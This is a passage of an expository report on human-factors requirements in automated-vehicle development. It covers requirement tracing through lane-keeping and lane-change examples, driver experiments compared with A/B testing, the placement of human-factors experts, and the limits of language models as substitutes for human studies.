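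| Ecological interface design | An analysis of the task and its limits | Requirements for what a display must show | Mostly as hazards that the driver needs to see | One display improved driving in a simulator |
| European code of practice | A planned function and 155 questions | Documented decisions and a list of gaps | Yes, in several topics | None; its content comes from industry experience |

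The lack of evidence matters less for some of these frameworks than for others. A manager can judge a checklist fairly well by reading it and seeing whether it raises anything the team had missed. A requirements strategy is harder to judge in advance because it changes the way many people work, and its benefits, such as not having to repeat a study, may take years to appear.

The frameworks also complement each other. Suppose a team is developing a car that turns across a cycle lane. From the code of practice, the team would know to consider mixed traffic. Using STPA, it might find that a cyclist could take slow movement as a sign that the car is yielding. The team could then add a backlog question about which movements cyclists understand correctly, and a requirements strategy would set out who owns the answer and where the next team can find it. The team would still have to study cyclists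 to get the answer, because none of the frameworks supplies it.

Using all four at once would be a lot of work for developers who already see documentation as a burden. A team working on something unfamiliar doesn't yet know what to ask, so it will probably gain most from STPA. A company that keeps repeating old studies should sort out its requirements strategy first.

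## How can a human-factors requirement be broken down and traced through development?

A team can break down a human-factors requirement much as it would any other, but every detailed version has to stay linked to the human-factors reason for it. Otherwise an engineer may later change a number without knowing whom it is meant to protect. Practitioners disagree about whether these links are worth the effort, and they are harder to maintain when the driving software learns from data.

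### A lane-keeping example

Muhammad's thesis breaks lane keeping down into example requirements. Two of the researchers had worked with real requirements at a car company, where they also studied documents and talked informally to nine senior team members and feature owners. They concluded that requirements at any of the three levels (feature, system and software) can concern people. To keep the company's own requirements confidential, they invented the examples, which are shortened below.

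| No. | Feature level | System level | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid abrupt, jerky movement, for passengers' comfort | Lane detection gives accurate information, so that the car moves smoothly | Vision processing finds lane markers within 100 milliseconds, so that the driver gets real-time updates and isn't confused |
| 2 | Choose a lane position, central or slightly inside the boundary, to suit the situation | Steering control adjusts the lane position to the driver's preferences, within safety rules | The lane-detection algorithm makes few errors, so that the driver trusts it |
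| 3 | Stay at least X metres from vehicles over 4 metres long and Y metres from other road users, so that the driver feels safe | Lane detection adapts the strength and type of alerts to the driver | None |

The thesis uses these examples to show that human-factors requirements exist at every level. It does not claim that items with the same number belong together, but an engineer given such a list would probably assume they do, so the links are worth checking.

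The trace in the third row fails at the first step, because the feature requirement is about distance and the system requirement is about alerts. No distance appears below the top level, so a car could adapt its alerts perfectly and still pass a lorry with ten centimetres to spare. The four-metre limit also needs an explanation, because most family cars are longer than that.

In the second row, the top level bases lane position on the situation, and the level below bases it on the driver's preferences. If a driver prefers the centre of the lane, the car might therefore not move away from a lorry.

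The first row looks better, but the reason changes from comfort to smooth movement to confusion as the requirement is broken down. The thesis cites no measurement of how much delay confuses a driver. If a later team removed the lane display from the dashboard, late updates could no longer confuse anyone, so an engineer might relax the limit to 300 milliseconds to save processing power. But the steering uses the same lane markers, so the limit also served a second purpose, which the team had not recorded. At 30 m/s the car would now travel 9 metres before responding to a marker, instead of 3, and its corrections might become jerky.

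The breakdown could have preserved the distance in the third row. A lorry 2.5 metres wide and a car 1.8 metres wide, each in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, pass 1.35 metres apart. If a study found that drivers want 1.5 metres, and the distance measurement and the steering could each be wrong by 0.1 metres, the system would have to aim for 1.7 metres. The car would move over by 0.35 metres, leaving 0.5 metres between it and the other edge of its lane. The system requirement is then to aim for 1.7 metres, and two software requirements limit the errors to 0.1 metres each.

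An engineer can now use the reason behind each number to judge a proposed change. If a supplier offers a cheaper sensor with an error of 0.3 metres, the car would have to move over by 0.55 metres and come within 0.3 metres of the edge. The engineer can see that the cheaper sensor would affect how safe the driver feels, and can ask for a new study before accepting it.

### At which level do these requirements belong?

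The researchers put this question to their workshop of about 30 specialists, after explaining the levels with examples unrelated to human factors. Of the 16 people who answered, 12 placed human-factors requirements at the feature level, 4 chose the software level, and nobody chose "each level". The researchers then showed the lane-keeping examples and asked again. This time 20 people answered, of whom 12 chose "each level" and 8 chose the feature level.

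The researchers attribute the shift in answers to greater awareness and conclude that even experts need guidelines. But the presentation may have influenced the participants' answers, because they had just watched the presenters place a human-factors requirement at each level. Being asked the same question twice can also suggest to people that their first answer was wrong. Because more people answered the second time, the totals don't show how many changed their minds.

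A vote could not settle whether human-factors requirements can exist at the software level, because a single sound example is enough to show that they can. The 100-millisecond limit would be one if somebody had measured when drivers become confused. The two answers are also compatible, since a need such as feeling safe is usually introduced at the feature level but has to remain visible at every level where an engineer could compromise it.

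### The dispute over links and levels

Muhammad and colleagues interviewed 13 professionals, who disagreed more about traceability and decomposition than about most other practices. Two rejected traceability and two rejected decomposition, including a human-factors expert at a supplier who rejected both.

Those in favour described routines they already used. A senior specialist at a vehicle maker starts from people's physical and cognitive needs, derives specific requirements from them, and breaks these down into engineering requirements. An interface expert at a supplier said that for complex parts the company carefully maintains traceability at every step, recording possible issues, test results and software versions. The best argument for this care is that the people involved may never meet. Without traceability, an engineer at a camera supplier would have no way to learn that a range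 limit exists to avoid startling drivers behind the car. Breaking requirements down also lets many teams work at once without each having to understand the whole vehicle.

The expert who rejected both practices called traceability "more or less only for reporting, not useful for developing". This is a serious objection because the developer who records a link gains little from it, while auditors and later teams benefit. A busy developer therefore has a reason to record links carelessly, and a wrong link can be worse than none if people rely on it. The same expert argued against breaking requirements down early in automated driving, when developers do not yet know "what the sensor can see" or how much the technology can do. A team that fixes a detection range too early may commit itself to one that no available sensor can reach.

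The other two rejections are weaker. The researchers counted one person as being against traceability, but that person was quoted as calling the way companies define levels useless for development, which is more a complaint about decomposition. The other said their company had no standard structure, which is not an argument against having one.

The objection to decomposition is mainly about timing. An agile process lead at another supplier breaks requirements down, implements and tests them, and returns with results in two or three weeks. A team that revises its breakdown this often can take account of what it learns about its sensors. The objection that traceability is "only for reporting" is weaker when regulators expect a safety case, because a manufacturer then needs the reporting to sell the car. Software may also reduce the work of tracing, though no tool can recover a link to a study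 that nobody wrote down. *TVR* (2025) proposes checking and recovering links between automotive requirements with a language model that receives relevant documents along with each question.

### When no part of the software detects lanes

Engineers traditionally build driving software from separate parts that detect lanes, predict what other road users will do, plan a path and steer. End-to-end systems instead learn the whole task from data. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes monolithic end-to-end systems, in which a single model turns sensor data into driving commands, from modular ones, which keep separate parts but train them together.

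A monolithic system has no separate lane-detection component to which an accuracy requirement could apply. This complicates safety work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) points out that ISO 26262 requires specifications and tests for individual software components. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts this approach to AI.

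Requirements about the car's behaviour are easier to keep using throughout development than requirements about its parts. For example, a tester can measure how much room the car leaves a lorry without knowing anything about the model inside. But when the car passes too close, the team can't easily tell whether it estimated the lorry's position wrongly or estimated it correctly and left too little room, and the two faults need different corrections.

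Modular systems have more parts to which a requirement can be attached than end-to-end systems. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) treats how finely to divide the task as a key design decision. If the parts are trained together, however, the steering may learn to compensate for errors in lane detection, so a limit on either part alone is less useful for predicting how the car will move. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) recommends modular or hybrid designs where the law requires every driving decision to be traceable. Tracing a decision through running software differs from tracing a requirement through development, but being able to inspect the same parts helps with both.

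In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with practitioners at one long-established car company, who proposed 12 questions about testing automated driving. Five practitioners rated the questions for importance. The two highest-rated, at 4.40 out of 5, were how a system's architecture affects testing and how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete. Adapting unit tests, which check one small part at a time, scored 4.00. Reusing safety evidence after retraining and updates scored 3.80, and testing data quality, on the grounds that "Data is requirement", scored 3.60. The researchers then looked for studies that addressed the top two questions. Of the 17 they selected, 16 were about generating difficult test scenarios, which can expose a fault but don't link it to a requirement.

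Retraining can also move a model's learned behaviour away from a written requirement that has stayed the same. In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) call this semantic drift. They interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers about the software vehicles use to sense their surroundings, and recommend keeping a register of overdue checks and linking each requirement to specific versions of the data and model. They work at Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg, like the group behind most of the evidence on human-factors requirements. Most of the remarks they quote are about changing technology and standards, and the diagnosis that links are missing is largely their own interpretation.

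One machine-learning engineer said the main requirement was that any regression be justified by a more important improvement elsewhere. Under that rule, a retrained car is allowed to startle more drivers if it also detects more pedestrians. That trade-off could be worthwhile, but nobody will know it has been made unless the team separately measures how often the car startles drivers.

Kou and colleagues offer the most detailed scheme for attaching requirements to learned software. They extend STPA, the hazard analysis that covers unsafe interactions as well as failures, from the finished car back through the design of scenarios, data preparation, training and verification. For a Level 3 motorway system, they consider what happens if the model predicts other vehicles' lane changes badly. They give four possible causes, each with a numbered requirement:

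| Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The training data contain too few complex lane changes | Add more of them |
| The model is too simple to pick up early signs of a lane change | Change the model so that it uses how movements develop over time |
| Information passes between modules too slowly | Share it faster |
| The loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors in training, gives lane changes too little weight | Redesign it |

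An engineer can follow the numbers from a hazard to a data set or a formula, as tracing through learned software requires. The requirements are hard to verify, because an instruction such as "redesign the loss function" doesn't specify how good the predictions must become. None of the requirements is based on a study of people. The scheme also assumes a modular system, although requirements for data and training could apply to a monolithic one too.

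Data requirements also cover the labels that people attach to recordings. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) examines how companies manage these requirements, and *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes a way to write them down. Small differences in labeling can affect what a model learns. For example, if the labels mark a lane change as starting when the wheels cross the line, a model trained on them may treat the turn signal as irrelevant.

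Another option is to surround the learned model with ordinary software. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), practical systems will probably need mechanisms that monitor or restrict the model's proposed actions, because formal proofs of safety lag far behind benchmark results. A monitor has its own specification, so developers can assign a requirement to it even when the model has no separate parts. However, the monitor needs its own reliable information about nearby vehicles, and it has to act early, because cancelling a lane change halfway through may startle people more than completing it would.

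### Tracing a lane change

Here is a complete trace for a Level 3 car that moves into a faster motorway lane while another driver approaches from behind in that lane. The numbers are invented, except those taken from a named study.

The requirement comes from the human-factors expert's wish not to surprise other road users. It narrows that wish to one person and one manoeuvre, so that the car shall not startle a driver approaching in the lane it is entering.

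Existing studies of people can help with the design of lane changes but don't establish the limits. In *Analysis of Truck Driver Behavior to Design Different Lane Change Styles* (2020), participants sat in the car behind an automated vehicle as it changed lanes. They found the distance as expected or a little longer, so the experiment can't show when a lane change becomes too close. The surrounding traffic also kept a constant speed. *Research on the Influence of Vehicle Speed on Safety Warning Algorithm* tested 35 drivers with a car approaching fast from behind, and analysed how hard that car braked at the last moment when a lane change was still safe. This shows where a lane change becomes unsafe, but drivers are probably startled well before that point. *Implementation of Road Safety Perception in Autonomous Vehicles in a Lane Change* (2022) found that people changing lanes kept a greater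 distance from a slower car behind than from a faster car ahead, although a further comparison agreed only partly. Requiring the same distance ahead and behind may therefore be wrong.

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* reports that a participant in the Delft merging experiment said the automated car "didn't know what he wanted to do—accelerate or stop". The requirement should therefore cover the car's speed while it is signalling, as well as distance.

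A team could take its limits from recorded traffic instead. *Approaches to Requirements Management and Traceability in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle Development* (2020), a post by Applied Intuition, which sells simulation tools, describes how developers who rely on machine learning derive limits this way. It also warns that an average human following distance may not leave enough time to react. Another limitation is that recordings show how late people signal but not whether the driver behind was startled.

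The team therefore runs its own study with participants in the position of the driver behind, varying the signal time and the gap. Suppose nearly all of them stay calm when the automated car signals for at least 3 seconds before crossing the line, keeps a steady speed during that time, and never makes them brake harder than 1.5 m/s². The team also allows 1.5 seconds for the driver behind to react, and wants the cars to end up at least one second apart.

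These conditions translate into a gap. If c is the closing speed in metres per second and the automated car is doing 25 m/s (90 km/h), the gap in metres when it crosses the line must be at least

gap = 1.5c + c² / (2 × 1.5) + 25

The three terms are the distance lost while the driver reacts, the distance lost while braking, and the one-second gap at the end. If the driver behind does nothing while the signal is on, the gap shrinks by another 3c before the car crosses the line, so the car must detect vehicles further back when it starts signalling.

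| Speed of the approaching car | Closing speed | Gap at the line | Gap when the signal comes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 km/h | 5 m/s | 41 m | 56 m |
| 130 km/h | 11 m/s | 82 m | 115 m |
| 144 km/h | 15 m/s | 123 m | 168 m |

A finding about people has become a requirement for a sensor. If the rear sensor reaches 120 metres, the car can change lanes on a road where traffic does 130 km/h but not where it does 144 km/h. An error of 1 m/s in measuring the other car's speed adds 12 metres to the required range at 130 km/h, which would exceed what the sensor can reach. This was the sceptical supplier expert's point about not knowing what the sensor can detect. The team couldn't have set the range at the start, but with this calculation it can weigh the options of a better sensor, a slower road or a new study.

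A crash-avoidance benchmark would be the wrong source for these limits. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the competent and careful driver in UN Regulation No. 157 doesn't begin emergency braking if the time to collision is more than 2 seconds. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, a car could therefore move in 11 metres ahead without triggering emergency braking. A real driver travelling at 108 km/h would then be little more than a third of a second behind that car.

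The software requirements depend on the design. In a system with separate parts, one requirement covers the range and accuracy of rear detection, another prohibits the planner from moving the car across the line without the required gap, and a third covers the signal. An end-to-end model needs training examples in which drivers signal early and leave enough room. The team has to remove or mark down recordings of people who signal late, or the model may learn to copy them. A separate monitor then checks the gap before the car signals and again before it crosses the line.

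Existing rules help organise the tests. UNECE divides an assisted lane change into switching on the signal, moving towards the lane boundary, carrying out the manoeuvre and returning to lane keeping, which gives testers fixed points for timing. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* treats timing, criticality and rear detection range separately, with test cases for the detection range. ISO (2026) has published requirements and test procedures for optional lane changes by Level 3 motorway systems.

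These tests can show only whether the car stays within its limits. To check that those limits keep people from being startled, the team needs to test people who were not in the original study. If 59 new participants each experience one lane change at the limit and none is startled, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar drivers would be. Each person should take part only once, because people soon learn to expect the manoeuvre.

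After release, the cars can record how hard drivers behind them brake in the five seconds after a lane change. Braking is only an indirect measure of whether those drivers were startled, so the team should also collect complaints and show some of the recordings to people who can judge them from the rear driver's position.

| Item | What the team records | What should trigger a review |
|---|---|---|
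| LC-1, source | The car shall not startle a driver approaching in the lane it is entering | A change in the law, or sales in a country with different driving habits |
| LC-2, human evidence | The study's participants, speeds, method and results | A new study that disagrees, or use on roads or among drivers that the study left out |
| LC-3, measurable behaviour | Signal for 3 seconds, steady speed, and no need for the driver behind to brake harder than 1.5 m/s² | Any change to LC-2 |
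| LC-4, software and data | Sensor range and accuracy, the monitor's rules, and versions of the model, training data and labels | Retraining, a software update, a new sensor, or a change to the labels or loss function |
| LC-5, tests | Results from simulation, the track and the 59 participants, with the software version | Any change to LC-3 or LC-4 |
| LC-6, monitoring | Braking by drivers behind, complaints and crashes | Hard braking after more than 1% of lane changes, or any crash during one |

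### When something changes

When any item changes, the items linked to it should be marked as doubtful until somebody has checked them. How far the check has to go depends on where the change began.

If a new study finds that older drivers need the signal for 4 seconds instead of 3, the change affects the technical requirements derived from that time. At 130 km/h the car would have to start signalling at a gap of 126 metres, which is beyond the sensor's 120-metre range. A software update alone can't solve that, so the manufacturer has to fit a better sensor, restrict the feature to slower roads, or decide openly that the requirement won't cover those drivers.

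Retraining is different because it might change any part of the car's behaviour without any change to the written requirements. The team should repeat all the behaviour tests for LC-3 before each release, including those that seem unrelated to the reason for retraining. Song and colleagues reviewed a method that compares two versions of a driving system in slightly altered scenarios and searches for cases where the behaviour has become worse. Practitioners thought it could support this sort of testing. The team doesn't have to repeat the study with people every time, but should if the new version moves in a way that LC-3 doesn't measure, such as by drifting towards the line before crossing it.

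Monitoring can also lead the team back to an earlier step in the trace. If drivers behind brake hard even though the cars kept to every limit in LC-3, retraining the model to meet those limits more precisely won't help. The study may have missed something, or drivers may have begun to follow automated cars more closely since it took place. The team then has to reopen LC-2 and study the drivers behind again.

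## Can scarce experts and slow experiments keep up with short development cycles?

A new driver study usually takes longer than a two-week sprint, and many companies have too few human-factors experts to follow every team. Teams can still make routine changes quickly if those changes stay within limits that earlier studies have tested. A change that raises a new question about people needs an experiment that runs alongside several sprints, and someone has to notice the question first. Research on how to organise this consists mostly of opinions from small groups of specialists, again collected by the Gothenburg group.

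### Experiments on websites and experiments with drivers

Software companies can experiment much faster through continuous experimentation, in which they repeatedly test small changes on live users and use the results to decide what to build next. The most common method is the A/B test, which gives each of two randomly chosen groups of users a different version and compares the outcomes. Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Booking.com use it. The car industry has also shown interest, and *The Automotive Take on Continuous Experimentation* (2020) is a case study of several companies.

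A human-factors experiment examines how people's abilities and limits affect the way they deal with a product. To find out whether the two could be combined, Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Experimentation and Human Factors An Exploratory Study*, interviewed eight specialists, who described these differences:

| | Continuous software experiment | Human-factors experiment |
|---|---|---|
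| Purpose | To find out how a change performs | To find out why people struggle with a system, trust it too much or avoid it |
| Data | System logs, performance figures, issue reports and clicks | Observations, interviews, eye movements, lane keeping and gaps to other cars |
| Sample | Can be very large, because the users are already online | Often small, because suitable participants are hard to find |
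| Duration | Typically at least a week | Often longer, sometimes months |
| Cost | Development, release and servers | Facilities, long preparation and payments to participants |
| Privacy | Sometimes needs personal information | Often needs detailed personal information, so data-protection law causes more work |

The contrast is less sharp than it appears in the table, because clicks are human behaviour too. But an A/B test may show only that people stopped using a button, while an experimenter in the room can ask them why.

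People also learn during an experiment, so a researcher can't simply repeat a sudden lane change a thousand times with the same driver.

*Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* (2026), a simulator study of typical size, tested how 26 novices and 25 experienced drivers took over from a Level 3 car in light and heavier traffic. Groups of this size can reveal large differences but may well miss small ones. By comparison, an A/B test on a popular website can have many thousands of people in each group.

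### What the eight specialists recommended

Four of the eight specialists were academics, three worked in industry and one worked in both. Four had more than ten years of experience in both human factors and continuous experimentation. The researchers had hoped to interview more people. They began each interview with definitions that distinguished the two kinds of experiment, which may have led interviewees to emphasise the differences.

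The specialists mainly advised planning ahead. A company can't run every experiment, so it should start with those most likely to change a design decision and fit them to the product's timetable. It should develop its measurements early, because validating them takes time. It should also have simulators, prototypes and tools ready before a team needs them, and record which design decisions led to each test. One interviewee, a data scientist, wanted this record built into the software that runs the experiments. Managers have to support this work because they fund it.

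The interviewees disagreed about who could run experiments with people. A user-experience expert thought developers could manage with some training: "If you follow a specific procedure, then I think it's not a problem." A researcher thought someone who had only run quantitative experiments on technical systems could not do it well. They may have had different experiments in mind. A developer can probably learn to run a standard test of whether people understand a symbol. Designing a new study of what startles drivers is much harder, because a poorly designed study can give results that look convincing but are wrong.

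In the later thesis, Muhammad concluded that continuous experimentation alone is not enough, because it provides quick feedback but leaves no room for the experiments that human factors requires. This is a judgement based on the interviews, as no company in the study had relied on continuous experimentation alone and failed.

A simpler reason to accept the conclusion for automated vehicles is that an experiment on the road also matters to people who aren't users, such as the driver behind the automated car, and the manufacturer doesn't know who that driver is. In a website's experiment, the people who matter are users the company can contact.

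### A shorter turn signal in a two-week sprint

The invented motorway car signals for 3 seconds before moving into a faster lane. At the start of a sprint, a developer proposes cutting this to 2 seconds. When a car is approaching from behind at 130 km/h, the shorter signal would reduce the required detection range from 115 metres to 104. The 120-metre sensor could then cope with an error of 1 m/s in the other car's speed, which would solve a real problem. A programmer could make the change in an hour. The team has three ways to find out whether the shorter signal would startle more drivers behind.

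The quickest option is to read the original study. Suppose it tested signals of 1, 3 and 5 seconds, and 30% of participants were startled after 1 second of warning but only 2% after 3 seconds. The figure for 2 seconds is probably in between, but it would be 16% if the rate fell in a straight line and could be 4% if most of the benefit came early. The study therefore shows that warning time matters, but not how many drivers a 2-second warning would startle. If the developer had proposed 4 seconds instead, the study would probably have been enough, because few drivers were startled at either 3 or 5 seconds.

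A simulator study could answer the question directly. Participants would drive the car behind, and researchers would randomly give each of them a 2-second or a 3-second signal. If the shorter signal startled more people, its length would be the likely cause, and the researchers could ask people what they noticed. However, the team would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 2% to 10% in the share of people startled. A laboratory that tests eight people a day would need 35 working days to test both groups, but a two-week sprint has only ten. Detecting an increase from 2% to 5% would take about 590 people in each group.

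The team could instead repeat the 59-person test with new participants and the 2-second signal. This would take eight working days after recruitment and succeed only if nobody is startled. But even if the signal startles only 2% of people, the test has about a 70% chance of failing. A simulator also can't reproduce the danger of a real motorway, and volunteers may pay closer attention than a tired commuter.

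Fleet data are much more plentiful. The manufacturer could release the 2-second signal to a randomly chosen half of its cars and compare how hard the drivers behind them brake. If 1,000 cars each make ten such lane changes a day, the team will have 140,000 examples in two weeks. These would show how drivers respond on real roads and could reveal quite small differences in braking.

They would not show whether anyone was startled. A driver who lifts off the accelerator in fright may look like one who calmly makes room. The manufacturer can't ask the drivers, and it doesn't know how old they are or whether they saw the signal. The drivers also never agreed to be in an experiment that might frighten them. Collecting video to learn more about them could capture personal data, such as faces and number plates.

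The fleet's existing recordings would avoid the risk, because they include human drivers who signalled for about 2 seconds. But people who signal briefly may also tend to cut in closer, so the team couldn't tell whether the short signal or the close cut-in made the driver behind brake.

The team should therefore keep the 3-second signal for this sprint and start preparing the simulator study, with a named owner and a date for the result. If the study supports 2 seconds, the team can use a small release to check whether drivers brake harder in real traffic. The developer has to wait a few months, but the team can work on other things in the meantime.

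### Who should own the requirement?

None of this will happen if the team treats the change as an ordinary software setting. Muhammad and colleagues interviewed 13 professionals and asked whether clear ownership of human-factors requirements helps. Most said it did, some were neutral, and nobody disagreed. One senior manager's company had hired a product owner who spent half her time on user experience, and her team wrote the requirements. At another company, the product owner set the priorities and the designers worked out the details directly with engineers.

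They agreed less on whether product owners and other decision-makers need human-factors expertise themselves. Most were positive or neutral, but two rejected the idea. An agile process lead wanted product owners to take human behaviour into account. A senior technical specialist and a human-factors expert at a supplier both doubted that expertise belongs with a few decision-makers, but they would organise a company in opposite ways. The specialist described a human-factors team that was responsible for the subject and sometimes designed the system itself. The supplier's expert thought a separate group could not work, because everybody could have an opinion on these issues.

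Some of the support is also thin. One remark that the paper quotes in favour doesn't mention human factors. It is about the duty of portfolio owners, who oversee a range of products, to deliver value to customers.

In the turn-signal example, the product owner needs to know that the 3 seconds came from a study of drivers and whom to ask before changing it, but doesn't need to know how to design a simulator study. A company could automatically send an expert any proposed change to a number that trace links connect to a study. This would take little of the expert's time, but it would miss changes to any requirement that nobody had linked.

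### Eleven places to put an expert

A company with only a few experts also has to decide where in the organization to place them. Muhammad collected eleven options at the workshop of about 30 specialists, then sent a survey to 92 people, of whom 31 replied. Most respondents had human-factors expertise, and about half worked for vehicle makers. The table gives each option's main advantage and risk, and an estimate of how effective respondents thought it would be.

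| Where the expert works | Advantage | Risk | Estimated effectiveness (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-experience teams | Close to user-centred design | Other human-factors questions get less attention | 2.12 (1.08 to 3.17) |
| Feature requirements | Early influence on the product | The requirements may disappear at lower levels | 1.25 (0.32 to 2.20) |
| Whoever is responsible for the overall system | Awareness throughout the organisation | Too far from the development teams | 1.14 (0.16 to 2.14) |
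| Safety team | Attention to people's part in safety | Neglect of everything else | 0.93 (−0.03 to 1.88) |
| Dedicated human-factors team | Can concentrate on the subject | Poor communication with other teams | 0.83 (−0.17 to 1.81) |
| System requirements | None listed | None listed | 0.80 (−0.19 to 1.79) |
| System or feature evaluation team | Thorough checks near the end | Problems come to light late | 0.42 (−0.57 to 1.40) |
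| Product owners | Early and direct influence | Teams may stop looking for other advice | 0 (the comparison point) |
| Team for non-functional requirements (quality and constraints) | Attention to specific aspects | Too narrow | −0.53 (−1.50 to 0.46) |
| Software requirements | Attention to detail | Misses later problems and the view of the whole product | −0.74 (−1.77 to 0.28) |
| One expert in every team | Involved from start to finish | Expensive, and some teams have too little for an expert to do | Not in the survey |

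Respondents rated their agreement that each option would be effective, from strongly disagree to strongly agree. The researchers analysed the ratings with a Bayesian model, which starts with a wide range of possible values and narrows it using the answers. Each estimate compares an option with a reference option. The reference appears to be product owners, because that is the only surveyed option without its own estimate.

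A positive estimate means that respondents tended to rate an option above product owners, but its size is not in points on the rating scale. If the model is logistic, as is common, 2.12 means that the odds of a higher rating were about eight times as great for user-experience teams as for product owners. The odds would be about three and a half times as great for feature requirements and about three times as great for the overall-system owner.

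Under the model's assumptions, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. Only the first three intervals are entirely above zero, so the survey can't reliably distinguish the other six options from product owners. The top three intervals also overlap a good deal, so their order is uncertain.

Respondents also rated user-experience teams (3.96) and a dedicated human-factors team (3.76) as by far the easiest options to put into practice, while the overall-system owner scored −0.27. When they ranked the options by likely impact on the product, feature requirements came first and user-experience teams second. A company willing to try something harder to put into practice might therefore reasonably prefer feature requirements.

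All these figures measure opinions. Nobody compared vehicles from companies that had placed their experts differently, and the 61 people who didn't reply might have given other answers. The survey also left out an expert in every team, which the thesis calls arguably ideal, because the researchers wanted advice for companies that can't afford it.

The thesis describes the study as submitted to a journal in 2024, and there is no sign of a published version. The computer science bibliography dblp listed none on its page *Amna Pir Muhammad* in July 2025. Researchr's page of the same name, which covers conferences, listed none in February 2026. Others can check the analysis using the available data, *Supporting Data for Integrating Human Factors Expertise into Development of Automated Vehicles* (Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues, 2024).

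This would be worth doing because some numbers in the thesis don't match. For example, the text gives an interval of 0.19 to 1.30 for the effectiveness of feature requirements, but the results table gives 0.32 to 2.20. The text may come from an earlier analysis. Both intervals are above zero, so the conclusion is the same.

### The problem with the favourite

A user-experience team may be the wrong place for an expert on how the vehicle moves. That team would probably design the dashboard symbol that tells the occupant about a lane change, but engineers on other teams usually set the signal timing and the path across the line. An expert on the user-experience team might therefore improve the symbol and never hear about the proposal to shorten the signal.

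They may be popular partly because they are convenient. Companies already tend to use human-factors experts for interface work, so adding another one there takes little reorganisation. This would explain the high score for ease, and familiarity may also have raised the score for effectiveness.

Better interfaces can't solve every problem, even for the person inside the car. Novakazi's *Mind Over Matter* describes a study in which 16 people used simulated Level 2 and Level 3 systems on a public highway, with two different interfaces. People made errors with both interfaces, including confusion about which mode the car was in, and a major cause was what they already believed about such systems. The study did not examine drivers of other cars, but it is another reason not to limit experts to working on screens and warnings.

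Several survey respondents objected to choosing only one place for human-factors experts. One wanted them in many of these places, and another wanted them in the teams that deal with the problems directly. That is hard with few experts, but a company can choose carefully which teams they support. If four experts divide their time equally among 60 teams, each team gets less than three hours a week. If only 12 of those teams decide how the vehicle moves or communicates with people, each expert can support three of them, with about a day and a half a week for each.

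An expert could still formally belong to the user-experience team if the job includes reviewing feature requirements about movement. The expert's department matters less than whether they see the turn-signal proposal before the team accepts it.

### Can language models replace experts or participants?

Language models could save experts some time. A model can draft a user story, flag that "comfortable" has no measurable meaning, or search old studies for tests of signal timing. It is harder to show that a model can judge what people need.

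Recent experiments have begun to compare models' judgements with people's. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) compares 15 models with AI practitioners and a representative sample of the US public on which values they rate as important for responsible AI and how they resolve conflicts between those values. It also checks whether the resulting rankings match the priorities given to practical software requirements. Including both groups of people is sensible because a model might agree with practitioners and disagree with the public. In vehicle development, a model whose judgements match car engineers' would be a poor substitute for consulting cyclists.

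The experience of the person using the model may also matter. *Selecting Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) describes a controlled experiment with postgraduates on how access to a language model and professional experience together affect decisions about security requirements. The same question arises in a company with few human-factors experts, because most people relying on the model there would be engineers without training in human factors. They may not notice when a plausible suggestion is wrong.

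A language model's rankings may also influence people's decisions. In *Influence of LLM Prioritizations on Human Decisions in Requirements Engineering* (2026), which Muhammad also co-wrote, participants ranked requirements for two hypothetical projects and then reviewed a model's rankings. The study examines whether intuitive or analytical explanations affect people's trust, confidence and decisions. Teams could likewise record their own ranking before looking at the model's, so they can see what they changed afterwards.

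These experiments study judgements made at a desk. Even a model that ranked requirements exactly as people do might not correctly predict how quickly a driver notices a turn signal at 130 km/h.

A team could ask a model to play the driver behind, but collecting more answers wouldn't correct the model's errors. Suppose the 2-second signal would startle 12% of drivers and the model's answers put the figure at 4%. Asking it 10,000 times would narrow the margin of error to about 0.4 percentage points, but the estimate would still be 4%. Simulated drivers that move and react in real time suit the question better, although they also need checking against people.

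A team can test a model by having it predict the results of a driver study it has not seen. If it does well on several such studies, the team could use it to decide which signal times are worth testing, which might save a few weeks in the simulator. The team would still need people to set the limit, especially if the new situation differed from the earlier ones.

Automation is more useful once people have supplied that limit. After every change, software can check that the car signals for 3 seconds and keeps a steady speed, without involving an expert. Many human-factors tests can't yet be automated this way. A Swedish practitioner told Muhammad and colleagues that mature tests are formalised, "but we are lacking that formality".

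Faster programming doesn't shorten studies of drivers. If a change takes four days to program and seven weeks to test on people, halving the programming time saves two days. A company that programs faster will also raise new questions about people more often, so it may need to spend part of the savings on simulators, participants and experts to design the studies.
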